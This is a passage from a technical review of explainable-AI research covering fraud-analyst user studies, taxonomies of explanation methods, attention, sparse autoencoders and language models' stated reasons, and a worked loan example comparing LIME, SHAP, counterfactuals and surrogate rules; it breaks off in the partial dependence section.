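Suppose an analyst reviews 100 purchases of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. If she blocks ten honest purchases and misses five frauds, she loses $2,300 of a possible $34,000, or 6.8%. If she blocks five honest purchases and misses ten frauds, she loses $3,400, or 10%. Her accuracy is 85% in both cases, and it would also be 85% if she approved everything. The analysts in the new study had lower accuracy than that in every condition.

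| What analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Revenue lost, same study | Seconds per decision, same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
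| With random features | Not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | Not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

The score now made analysts more accurate instead of less. It also made them faster, mostly because they referred fewer cases to a senior colleague, and each referral counted as ten extra minutes. Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve accuracy or financial results, and it slowed analysts down. The fake explanations did about as well as the genuine ones. LIME had the highest accuracy but also the largest loss of revenue, so which method looked best could depend on the measure, although the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

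Analysts still felt better informed with genuine explanations. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and of 27% to 36% with explanations. They also rated the fake explanations as poor, so they could tell good information from bad, but this didn't change how well they decided.

The contrast between the studies is smaller than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The effect of the score itself clearly did change between the studies, but Amarasinghe and colleagues altered several things at once, so nobody can tell which change was responsible.

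The two studies share some weaknesses. They used only three analysts, though the retailer's partner had no others. The stages always came in the same order, so practice may have affected the results, and the analysts may have learned to ignore all explanations before the fake ones appeared. The studies also used cases where the model's predictions were uncertain, and explanations may be least helpful in such cases.

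### Simulated users in the fraud task

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) examined whether cheaper tests could have predicted the analysts' results. It compared the same three explanation methods using simulated users. It also scored how closely the features in each explanation matched those that analysts consider important. For fraudulent transactions, TreeInterpreter scored 2.21, TreeSHAP 2.15 and LIME 2.05.

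LIME came last on this score and in one version of the simulation, and real analysts had also lost the most money when using it. A plausible reason is that LIME cited the same feature in about 90% of its explanations, as Jesus and colleagues had found. A feature cited for nearly every transaction does little to separate fraud from honest purchases.

But the agreement is weak evidence. A measure that ranked three methods at random would put LIME last one time in three, and the differences in money lost may be due to chance. Even with a perfect ranking of the three, the retailer wouldn't have learned that it could do as well by showing no explanation. The simulation by Nofshin and colleagues is a more demanding test, because they checked many of its predictions on real people.

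### The case for formal measures

The fraud studies also show why researchers keep using formal measures. Testing one more explanation method on 500 transactions would take an expert roughly a full working day, and the analysts couldn't review the same transactions twice. A formal score avoids both problems, and another team can repeat the calculation exactly. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that realistic experiments are expensive and may slow the field down. They want researchers to find out why cheap tests fail and use those findings to design ones that work.

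A formal measure can also guide the design of a method. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) point out that a computer can adjust an explanation method to improve a formal score, but often can't adjust it to improve its usefulness in a real task. It would be impractical to run a new experiment with fraud analysts after every small adjustment. Nauta and colleagues similarly suggest including such measures in a model's training, to improve accuracy and interpretability together.

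An explanation method can optimise the wrong objective, as the health-risk algorithm did when it predicted cost instead of need. A method optimised for short rules could produce rules that are short but not useful. Any mismatch between an unvalidated measure and real usefulness matters more when a computer optimises that measure harder.

A formal measure is the right evidence for some claims, such as the claim that an explanation reflects what the model computed. A reader can't tell this from how convincing the explanation is, but an automatic test can hide the features that the explanation marks as important and check whether the model's score drops. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, contrast this with their own approach, in which people predict how the model will respond to an edited input. A method meant to inform people has to pass both tests, because the automatic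 one only checks the explanation against the model and doesn't measure whether a reader learned anything from it.

Suh and colleagues also accept that some work needs no user study. If scientists use explanations to discover a principle, other experts can check the principle directly. For most other claims, they compare explanation methods to drugs, which companies can't sell based on laboratory results alone. They add that recruiting a representative group of people is no harder in principle than assembling a representative set of test data, which AI researchers do routinely.

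Chen, Li and colleagues would keep formal measures but tie each one to a narrow use. They compare explanation methods to medical instruments such as the X-ray, which can reveal a broken bone but not whether the patient is healthy. In their example, a data scientist worries that a model recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them, a concern specific enough for researchers to test whether a method detects the fault. Researchers should also try simpler tools first, since showing users how confident a model is has sometimes worked about as well as an explanation.

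Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a similar approach, which they call *task-grounded objective evaluation*. Researchers would hypothesize that a property such as stability or sparsity predicts human performance on a particular task, and use it as a stand-in for that performance only after experiments had confirmed the connection. Their checklist for new papers includes a precise definition, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete use, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting or a validated substitute.

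They consider the objection that theory can follow practice, as it did in deep learning, where engineers built successful networks before anyone could explain why they worked. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, rising accuracy on shared benchmarks, and that explanation research has no equivalent. The fraud studies support this, since even two careful experiments on one task disagreed about whether the model's score helped.

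Validating a measure would still take a lot of testing with people. A meaningless measure has a one in six chance of ranking three explanation methods in the same order as a human experiment. With five methods the chance falls to 1 in 120, but the experiment also has to include enough decisions to show that the methods differ. In the fraud task, 500 decisions per method were not enough. Researchers would have to repeat this validation for each new kind of task, although everyone working on that kind of task could then reuse the measure with little effort.

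## How the surveys classify explanation methods

Researchers can reuse a test result only if they know which explanations and which tasks are of the same kind. Surveys of explainable AI have classified hundreds of explanation methods but have done much less to classify the tasks. They have also produced competing taxonomies. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) identifies six papers from 2021 alone that presented some form of taxonomy.

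### Four recurring axes

Most surveys place a method on some or all of these axes:

- *Readable by design or post hoc.* People can follow some models directly, such as the pneumonia team's logistic regression. For others, a separate method has to produce an explanation after training. Surveys often call readable models *transparent* or *ante hoc*.
- *Local or global.* An explanation may cover one decision or the whole model.
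- *Model-specific or model-agnostic.* A method that reads the weights inside a neural network works only on neural networks. One that just feeds in inputs and records the outputs works on any model.
- *Form of output.* An explanation may be a list of numbers, a set of rules, a heat map, a similar past case or a sentence.

Speith reviewed eleven papers published between 2019 and 2021. They largely agreed on these axes, except for the form of output, which they handled in many different ways.

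Many methods fall between the two ends of an axis. A *cohort* explanation, for example, covers a group of similar cases, so it is neither local nor global. Whether a model is transparent or needs a post hoc explanation can also depend on the reader's expertise. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count logistic regression as transparent, but say that non-experts may need a post hoc method, such as a chart, to understand it.

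### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Whether a model is readable by design also depends on what a person has to understand about it. Lipton distinguished understanding the whole model (*simulatability*), its parts (*decomposability*) and its training (*algorithmic transparency*). Many later surveys built on these terms.

Lipton noted that simulatability could refer to a model's total size or to the work needed for one prediction, and that the first can grow much faster than the second. A doctor could easily answer the ten questions a decision tree requires for one patient, but the whole tree can contain 1,023 questions, too many to keep in mind. By the standard of simulatability, no type of model is inherently readable, and a linear model with thousands of features may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

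A model with anonymous or heavily processed features isn't decomposable, however simple its arithmetic, because people can't tell what those features mean. Lipton pointed out that linear models often need such features to match the accuracy of deep networks, which usually work from raw data that people can recognise.

Linear models have algorithmic transparency, but Lipton saw no guarantee that the training methods for deep networks would work on new problems. He added that humans have none of these kinds of transparency.

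Lipton treated simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency as separate ideas. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues arranged them as nested classes, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. This nesting doesn't match Lipton's definitions. The background section's neural network with eleven numbers is simulatable in Lipton's sense, since a person with a calculator can work through it. But its numbers have no intuitive meaning, so it isn't decomposable, and training may end in different solutions, so it isn't algorithmically transparent.

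### Four problems in symbols

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) gives the most formal classification. It classifies methods first by the problem they are meant to solve, and defines each problem by its inputs and outputs.

Let *b* be a black box, such as the pneumonia network, which takes a patient's features *x* and returns a class *b*(*x*). Let *D* be a set of patient records with their outcomes. In slightly simplified notation, the four problems are:

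| Problem | What goes in | What comes out | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | The black box and the data | A readable model *g* that imitates the whole black box, and a set of explanations *E* drawn from it | *f*(*b*, *D*) = *g*, then explain(*g*) = *E* |
| Outcome explanation | The black box, the data and one case | A readable local model *l*, and an explanation *e* of that case | *f*(*b*, *D*) = *l*, then explain(*b*, *l*, *x*) = *e* |
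| Inspection | The black box and the data | A picture or text *v* that shows some aspect of how the black box behaves | *f*(*b*, *D*) = *v* |
| Transparent design | The data only | A readable model *c*, which can explain itself globally or locally | *learn*(*D*) = *c* |

The first two problems usually call for what Guidotti and colleagues name *reverse engineering*. For the pneumonia network, it would work like this:

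1. A researcher feeds patient records to the network, real or artificial, and notes its answers.
2. The researcher trains a decision tree on those answers instead of on what happened to the patients.
3. On new patients, the researcher checks how often the tree and the network agree. This is the tree's fidelity.

Trepan, a program from 1996, is an early example. Ordinary tree-building methods run short of data towards the bottom of a tree, where each question applies to only a few patients. Trepan can avoid this by getting the network's predictions for as many extra cases as it needs.

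Fidelity is different from accuracy. Suppose the network is right about 90 of 100 patients and the tree agrees with it on 95. If the tree disagrees with the network only where the network is right, the tree is right about 85 patients. If it disagrees only where the network is wrong, it is right about 95, which makes it more accurate than the network even though it misdescribes the network on five patients.

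Guidotti and colleagues sort methods by the type of black box, the type of data and the form of explanation. They list eight forms, including trees, rules, typical examples and heat maps. Of the 54 methods they summarize, 22 address model explanation, 13 inspection, 12 transparent design and seven outcome explanation. Forty of the 54 work on tables of data, such as patient records.

The survey's definitions treat the model *b* only as a function from inputs to outputs, so two networks with different weights but identical outputs count as the same *b*. Strictly, no method that fits the formulas can depend on what happens inside a network, but the survey includes several that do, such as methods that show which neurons respond to an input.

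A more serious omission is that the formulas have no symbol for who has to understand the result, how much time they have or what they need to decide, even though Guidotti and colleagues require the result to be understandable to humans.

### Other ways to divide the field

In *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), Adadi and Berrada discuss 381 papers on explanation methods, ways of measuring explanations, and how people think and work with machines. They sort the methods by whether the model is readable by design, whether the explanation is local or global, and whether the method works on any model.

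In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) classify explanations of deep networks by which aspect of the network they describe. An explanation of *processing* gives an account of why one input led to one output. It condenses the network's many operations, which number about ten billion per picture in ResNet, a popular image classifier. An explanation of *representation* describes what information the network contains, for instance by showing what makes a single unit respond. Gilpin and colleagues compare the first to tracing a program's steps and the second to looking at its data structures. A separate class, *explanation-producing systems*, covers networks designed to be easier to explain.

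This division is useful because different kinds of method need different tests. A simple model that imitates a network can be tested by checking whether it agrees with the network, but a method meant to find a human concept inside a network needs another test. Researchers tested one such method by training versions of a network on different sets of pictures that had the name of the class printed on them. The printed name was more reliable in some sets than in others, so some networks learned to rely on it and others didn't. The researchers could then check whether the method identified the networks that relied on the name.

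The processing class is less coherent. Gilpin and colleagues describe the explanations in it as justifications that don't represent the underlying decision process. That description fits a decision tree trained to imitate a network, but it fits less well for the heat maps in the same class, which researchers calculate directly from the network's weights.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues arranged about 400 works into two taxonomies. One separates readable models from post hoc methods, and the other covers deep learning in more detail. They divide post hoc explanations into six types: text, visualisation, local explanation, explanation by example, simplification and feature relevance. The first four closely follow Lipton, who had offered them as common approaches, not as exclusive classes. An explanation can be both local and textual, because "local" refers to how much of the model it covers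 and "text" refers to its form.

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 70 surveys, over 50 of them in detail. They searched for work published from 2010 to 2021 and scanned the first 300 results of each Google Scholar search. They found that even the most detailed surveys each included features of explanation methods that the others left out. Their taxonomy combines these features. It separates the thing to be explained (the *explanandum*) from the component that explains it (the *explanator*), and includes ways of evaluating the result. They used it to classify more than 50 methods, which they chose for variety.

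| Survey | By design or post hoc | Local or global | One type of model or any | Form of output | Other ways of sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Type of data |
| Adadi and Berrada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | None central |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Partly | No | No | No | Processing or representation |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Yes | "Local" is one post hoc type | Yes | Yes, mixed with other features | Type of data; layers and other parts of deep networks |
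| Schwalbe and Finzel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Thing explained; type of evaluation |

### What the surveys took from Doshi-Velez and Kim

The surveys borrowed different parts of the 2017 paper. Guidotti et al. and Barredo Arrieta et al. adopted its definition of interpretability, and Schwalbe and Finzel adopted its three levels of evaluation. Gilpin et al. summarised both the levels and the argument from incompleteness, but deliberately based their own classes on the focus of the method. They wrote that other taxonomies are based on the purpose of explanations.

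Guidotti and colleagues came closest to using the factors that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed for comparing tasks. They kept scope (local or global), time and expertise, but left out the area and severity of incompleteness. They also kept the exemption for systems whose errors have no important consequences.

Guidotti and colleagues found little about the three factors in the literature. Papers only implied whether their explanations were local or global. Few considered the user's expertise, and none measured how long people took to understand an explanation. Some used the size of a model as a rough measure of its complexity. Guidotti and colleagues' own summary of methods also leaves out time and expertise, presumably because the papers reported so little about them.

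Incompleteness was the factor that connected an explanation to the reason for wanting one. If a survey leaves it out, a hospital can learn that a method gives local explanations of neural networks, but not whether the method is likely to reveal a problem like the one with asthma.

### Sorting by technique instead of use

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a common taxonomy of applications as well as methods. They asked researchers to state how their problem was incomplete, the level at which they evaluated the explanation, and which features of the task and the method mattered. For example, someone building a safe healthcare agent might report that the system lacked some relevant inputs, that users needed explanations of single decisions, and that the test took place in the real application. Researchers working on sparse linear models might also address missing inputs, but provide global explanations.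 A reader could then see that the two projects addressed the same kind of gap with explanations at different scales.

Most surveys sort explanation methods by technique, so they can put explanations that suit different purposes in the same class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers build two decision trees to imitate the pneumonia network. One applies at most three tests to each patient and matches the network's output for 80% of patients. The other applies up to twelve and matches it for 97%. Both are post hoc, global, model-agnostic explanations in the form of a tree, so they fall in the same class on every common axis. An auditor looking for rare errors would probably need the larger tree, while a doctor who wants a quick impression of the network might prefer the smaller one.

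Barredo Arrieta and colleagues collected the goals that researchers gave for explanations, along with the audiences for each goal. They list more than 100 works under informativeness, 14 under fairness, nine under trustworthiness and one under privacy. But this list is separate from their taxonomies, which group methods mainly by model and technique, so someone looking for a method to detect unfairness has to compare the two. Schwalbe and Finzel explicitly left the analysis of particular uses out of their survey, although they called it essential for choosing a method.

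Sorting methods by technique makes the classification easy to check. Anyone can see whether a method uses a network's weights, whereas claims about what it is good for usually need an experiment that nobody has run. Sorting by technique also suits the readers Guidotti and colleagues had in mind, researchers who already know their problem, their type of black box and the explanation they want. It is less useful to hospital managers, who usually don't know what explanation they want.

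*Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) divides the field by purpose into two "cultures", one that produces explanations to serve people and their values and another that produces them to examine and validate models. Biecek and Samek argue that the second is underexplored and that the field's divergent goals are slowing progress. Their division is much coarser than the usual axes, but unlike most of them, it separates a patient's need for an understandable reason from a developer's need to find faults.

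### Faults in the taxonomies

Speith examined how researchers build taxonomies and found four approaches. Some group methods by how they work, for example putting together those that make small changes to the input. Others group them by what they produce, and a third set uses independent axes like those above. The rest, including Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, mix these approaches. Speith thinks grouping methods by how they work is most useful to people inventing new ones, while grouping them by what they produce helps people choosing one for an application.

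One fault of these classifications is that some of the names are confusing. Several surveys use "explanation by simplification" to mean building a simpler model that imitates the original, though the phrase could equally mean simplifying the original itself. "Transparent" is also misleading, since someone can see every weight in a network and still not understand it.

Surveys also put the same method into different classes. The methods in the table are well known, and each row shows two or more classes that Speith found for one of them:

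| Method | What it does | Classes in different surveys |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Fits a simple model around one decision | Surrogate model; simplification; feature importance |
| DeepLIFT | Scores the inputs of a neural network | Based on changing the input; based on the model's structure |
| Integrated gradients | Also scores the inputs of a neural network | Based on gradients; based on changing the input |
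| Counterfactual explanations | State what would have to differ for another decision | Local explanation; explanation by example |
| TCAV | Measures how much a concept chosen by the user matters to a class | Concept model; explanation built from other explanations |

Some of these disagreements are harmless. LIME can correctly be labelled a surrogate, simplification or feature-importance method, because it fits a simpler surrogate model whose weights show which features were important. The mistake is to present these labels as alternatives. Speith criticizes taxonomies that list simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation as separate categories, since LIME could plausibly belong to all four.

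Surveys also disagree about the distinction between readable models and post hoc explanations, although they agree on it more than on any other. In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi developed a technique that reconstructs a picture from the values inside a trained image network. Lipton treats this as a post hoc visualisation, but Guidotti and colleagues list it under transparent design. Guidotti and colleagues also put additive models with terms for pairs of features under model explanation. Such a model fits more naturally under transparent design, because Caruana and colleagues trained one directly on the pneumonia records, without any black box to imitate.

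Speith reviewed only eleven papers and didn't search the literature systematically, so the review can't show how common each fault is. But a few clear examples are enough to show that a reader shouldn't rely on one taxonomy alone.

### Speith's three remedies

Speith's first proposal is a combined taxonomy that keeps the usual axes and adds separate ones for how a method works, what it produces and the format in which people see the result. A method can have more than one value on an axis, so LIME can count as both a surrogate model and a feature attribution. Labels such as "local" and "visual" are no longer alternatives, because they are on different axes.

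This avoids false alternatives, but it describes methods more than it groups them. Speith lists four ways of working, three kinds of result and seven formats. Combined with local or global and model-specific or model-agnostic, these give 4 × 3 × 7 × 2 × 2 = 336 possible descriptions of a post hoc method, even if each method gets only one value per axis. Speith criticised an earlier scheme with more than 30 dimensions for losing the overview that a taxonomy should give.

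The second proposal is a searchable database. Users could choose the axes that matter to them and compare the methods that match, so a psychologist could search by format and ignore how the methods work. Somebody would still have to classify each method, and existing surveys often classify the same method differently. The database could at least record these differences and the reasons for them.

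The third is a decision tree of questions that leads a user to a suitable method. The first question might be whether the system already exists, and later ones would cover what the explanation should look like. Speith suggests different trees for different fields, because a method acceptable for film recommendations may be unsuitable where lives are at stake.

The decision tree comes closest of the three to what Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted, since it can start from the user's situation. It also depends most on experiments showing which methods help with which tasks, and researchers have run few of those.

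### Attention weights

Language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, test these classes harder than the pneumonia models do. Most use *attention*. To process a word, the network gives every word it is looking at a weight between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1. It then mixes the words' internal values in those proportions:

result = weight₁ × value₁ + weight₂ × value₂ + …

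A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, so a heat map of the weights over the text can look like an explanation and still mislead people about which words were important. Suppose a network processes a patient's notes and gives "fever" a weight of 0.7 and "breathing" a weight of 0.3. If their internal values are 0.1 and 2, "fever" contributes 0.07 and "breathing" contributes 0.6, more than eight times as much.

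Attention weights fit neither side of the division between readable models and post hoc explanations. The network itself computes them while making its prediction, so they aren't post hoc, but they don't make the rest of the network readable. Gilpin and colleagues class attention as explanation-producing. They acknowledge that attention units aren't trained to produce explanations for people, but say the units directly reveal which information passes through the network.

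That is true of a single step, but a large language model repeats the mixing through many layers, with many sets of weights in each. After the first layer, the internal value for "fever" may already include information from a nearby "no", so a later weight on "fever" is not a weight on that word alone.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train on the internal values of the first. It tries to describe those values as a combination of a few features from a long list. In a common version, it turns a set of internal values *h* into feature strengths *z*, and then uses the features to rebuild *h*:

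*z* = max(0, *Wh* + *a*)
*ĥ* = *Vz* + *c*

Here *W*, *V*, *a* and *c* hold the numbers that training adjusts. Training tries to keep this quantity small:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first part penalises errors in rebuilding the internal values. The second penalises strong or numerous features, so that only a few are active at once. λ sets the balance between the two parts. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and name the feature accordingly, for example "fever".

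This is clearly a post hoc method, and it explains representation in Gilpin and colleagues' sense. It is harder to place on the other axes. The full list of named features describes globally what the model represents, while the few features active in one sentence give a local description. The method isn't model-agnostic, because it needs access to a network's internal values, but the same procedure works on many kinds of neural network. It matches Guidotti and colleagues' verbal description of the inspection problem but not their formula, which includes only the black box's inputs and outputs.

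The classes also don't distinguish between the explanation's two parts, the reconstruction and the feature names, which can fail separately. The autoencoder may rebuild the internal values badly and lose something the model uses, or people may misname a feature even when the reconstruction is good. For example, a feature called "fever" might also respond to descriptions of hot ovens, which researchers would miss if they looked only at medical texts. A fidelity score for the reconstruction wouldn't reveal the naming error.

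### A language model's own reasons

A language model can also state its reasons in ordinary sentences. Surveys had classes for written explanations before such models were widespread, but for other kinds of systems. Lipton described a program that chose moves in a game while a separate model explained its strategy in words. This second model learned to imitate human players' explanations, and Lipton warned that plausible explanations might not describe the program's decisions faithfully. Gilpin and colleagues described networks that learn from human-written explanations and add a "because" sentence to an answer they have already chosen.

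When someone asks a language model why it rated a patient high risk, the reply resembles these explanations in form and timing, but it doesn't come from a separate method applied after training, because the same network produces both the rating and the reason. The model isn't readable by design either, since a person can read its sentences without being able to follow the calculations that produced them.

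When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it uses that text as part of the input for the answer, so the reasoning can influence the result, unlike a justification written afterward. The reasoning may still leave out something that mattered. Both kinds of text are local explanations in sentences, and they fall in the same place on most of the surveys' axes. Speith suggests fidelity as a possible further axis, which would help distinguish them, but a method's fidelity would have to be measured by experiment and might vary between models or questions.

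Researchers can test a stated reason by changing the facts it mentions. If a model's stated reason for rating a patient as high risk is her fast breathing, they can change the notes to say that her breathing is normal and run the model again. A lower rating would be evidence that breathing mattered. An unchanged rating would cast doubt on the explanation without disproving it, because the patient's age alone might have been enough for a high rating. If the model writes its reasoning before its answer, researchers can also edit that reasoning and see whether the answer changes. This shows whether the model uses the written reasoning, but not whether that reasoning is complete.

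## One refused loan explained by five methods

Explanation methods in the same class can give different answers about the same decision. The reasons are easier to see in a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on three yes-or-no facts: whether they have a stable job (A), whether their debt is low (B) and whether they have no late payments on record (C). Each counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The bank's formula, invented for this example, is:

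score = 0.2 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.3BC

BC means B × C, so a clean payment record adds 0.3 to the score of someone with low debt and nothing to anyone else's. The bank approves scores of 0.6 or more.

| Stable job (A) | Low debt (B) | No late payments (C) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Refused |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | Refused |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Refused |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Approved |
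| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Refused |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | Refused |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Refused |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | Approved |

One applicant has a stable job, high debt and some late payments. She scores 0.4, so the bank refuses her. Each of the five methods below works from scores or decisions like those in the table, so none needs the formula. Depending on the method, her late payments account for none, some or all of the refusal.

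### LIME: a simple model fitted nearby

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's outputs for similar cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the steps:

1. Make up cases that resemble the applicant by changing some of her facts.
2. Get the black box's score for each one.
3. Give more weight to the cases that are most like her.
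4. Fit a linear model with few features to these scores, and read off its weights.

If *f* is the black box, *g* the simple model and π(*z*) the weight given to a made-up case *z*, LIME looks for the *g* that makes this as small as possible:

Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features *g* uses. With only three features, the loan example doesn't need one.

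Suppose LIME uses only the applicant and the three people who each differ from her in one fact. Without a stable job she would score 0.2 instead of 0.4, so the job gets a weight of 0.2. With low debt she would score 0.5, so low debt gets 0.1. With no late payments she would still score 0.4, so a clean record gets 0.

If LIME uses all eight cases and weights them equally, the best linear fit is 0.125 + 0.2A + 0.25B + 0.15C. A clean record now has a weight of 0.15, and low debt has replaced the job as the most important fact. This model is wrong by 0.075 in every case, so it gives our applicant 0.325 instead of 0.4.

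Ribeiro and colleagues' weighting lies between these extremes. They set π to exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the applicant and the user chooses σ. If *D*² is the number of changed facts and σ is 1, a case with one change counts 0.37 times as much as the applicant herself, and a case with three changes counts 0.05 times as much. The weight on a clean record is then 0.08. The choice of σ can therefore move this weight anywhere between 0 and 0.15, and the applicant will probably never hear about that choice.

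The narrowest version describes single changes perfectly but predicts larger ones poorly. It gives her a score of 0.5 for low debt and a clean record together, when the real score would be 0.8. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well *g* fits and showing the result to the user.

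Real models have too many possible inputs to list, so LIME draws its made-up cases at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in LIME's training process.

Exact weights don't matter for every purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism classes with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A developer who sees "Posting" near the top of LIME's list has found a fault, whatever the word's exact weight.

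### SHAP: dividing up a difference

SHAP takes the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score and divides it among the facts about her. It uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to share a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied it to model predictions in general.

Take as the reference someone with no stable job, low debt and no late payments, who scores 0.6 and just gets a loan. Our applicant scores 0.2 less. SHAP changes the reference person's facts into hers one at a time and records how the score moves. The result depends on the order:

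- If debt changes before the payment record, high debt costs 0.4 and the late payments then cost nothing.
- If the payment record changes before debt, the late payments cost 0.3 and high debt then costs only 0.1.

Debt comes first in half of the possible orders, so high debt gets an average of −0.25 and late payments get −0.15. The stable job adds 0.2 in any order. The three contributions add up to −0.2, which is exactly the gap between the two people. For *n* features, the general formula for the contribution of feature *i* is:

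φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* runs over every set of features other than *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference person's. The factorial factor is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction among its features has three properties. First, the contributions add up exactly to the prediction, which those from the fit to all eight cases did not. Second, a missing feature gets a contribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature matters at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its contribution does not fall.

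The proof assumes that someone has already defined what it means for a feature to be missing. If the reference person has no stable job, high debt and late payments, our applicant's job gets +0.2 and her late payments get 0, because both people have late payments. Lundberg and Lee start from the model's average prediction instead of a single person. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average is 0.425, and the contributions are +0.1 for the job, −0.0875 for debt and −0.0375 for late payments. Her job now has the largest contribution, whereas debt had the largest when the reference was the person who just got a loan.

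A SHAP value also does not measure how much someone would gain by fixing a problem. The applicant's late payments have a value of −0.15 when she is compared with the approved person, but a clean record would gain her nothing while her debt is high and 0.3 once it is low.

### Counterfactual explanations: what would have to change

A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing up the score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. They look for the smallest change to the facts that produces the result the person wants. If *x* is the applicant, *x*′ a changed version of her and *y*′ the desired output, the search minimises:

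λ (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The distance *d* keeps the changes small. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. For the loan, *f* can be the decision, with 1 for approval, and *d* can count the changed facts. No single change would get the applicant approved, but low debt and a clean record together raise her score to 0.8. The explanation is that the bank would have approved her if her debt had been low and she had made no late payments.

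The bank needs to choose the target carefully. If it aimed for a score of exactly 0.6 instead of an approval, a large λ would favour the person with low debt, a clean record and no stable job, and the bank would advise the applicant to reduce her debt, clear her record and give up her job.

A poor choice of distance can also produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. One Black student had an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With an unscaled distance, the search gave race meaningless fractional values. After the researchers restricted race to the two values in the data, the student needed to be white and have a grade average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9 for the network to predict an average result. When they also scaled each feature by how much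 it varies, the grade average became a plausible 3.4 and the exam score 33.4, but the student still had to be white.

This is evidence that the network's prediction for that student depended on race. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that doesn't mention race wouldn't show that the prediction was independent of race, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on. For example, the loan applicant's counterfactual doesn't mention her job, which accounts for half of her score.

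A counterfactual may also depend on something the person can't change soon, such as a record of late payments. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals. That wouldn't help this applicant much, since every route to approval requires both low debt and a clean record.

### A surrogate rule

Someone who wants to understand the bank's decisions in general could replace the model with a rule that imitates it. The rule "Approve if debt is low and there are no late payments" gives the same decision as the model in all eight cases, so its fidelity is 8 out of 8.

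The rule omits the stable job, even though a job adds 0.2 to every score. The omission is correct because the rule imitates decisions, and at a threshold of 0.6 the job never changes one. If the bank lowered the threshold to 0.5, a perfect rule would require low debt and either a stable job or a clean record. A surrogate with perfect fidelity can therefore leave out a factor that will matter once the bank changes its policy.

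"Approve if debt is low" is simpler and matches the model in 6 cases out of 8, the same score as a rule that refuses everyone. Fidelity also depends on which cases are counted. If only five of a bank's last 100 applicants had low debt and late payments, the simple rule would match 95 of the 100 decisions. Our applicant would still get bad advice from it, because paying off her debt would bring her to only 0.5. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of fidelity that compares the two models on the cases used to train the surrogate. This can overstate the surrogate's fidelity, so a test on new cases is safer.

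### Partial dependence: the average effect

Partial dependence shows how the average score changes with one feature. The analyst takes a set of applicants, gives them all late payments, and averages the model's scores. The analyst then gives them all a clean record and averages again. For *n* applicants with jobs *aᵢ* and debts *bᵢ*, the average at a payment record of *c* is:

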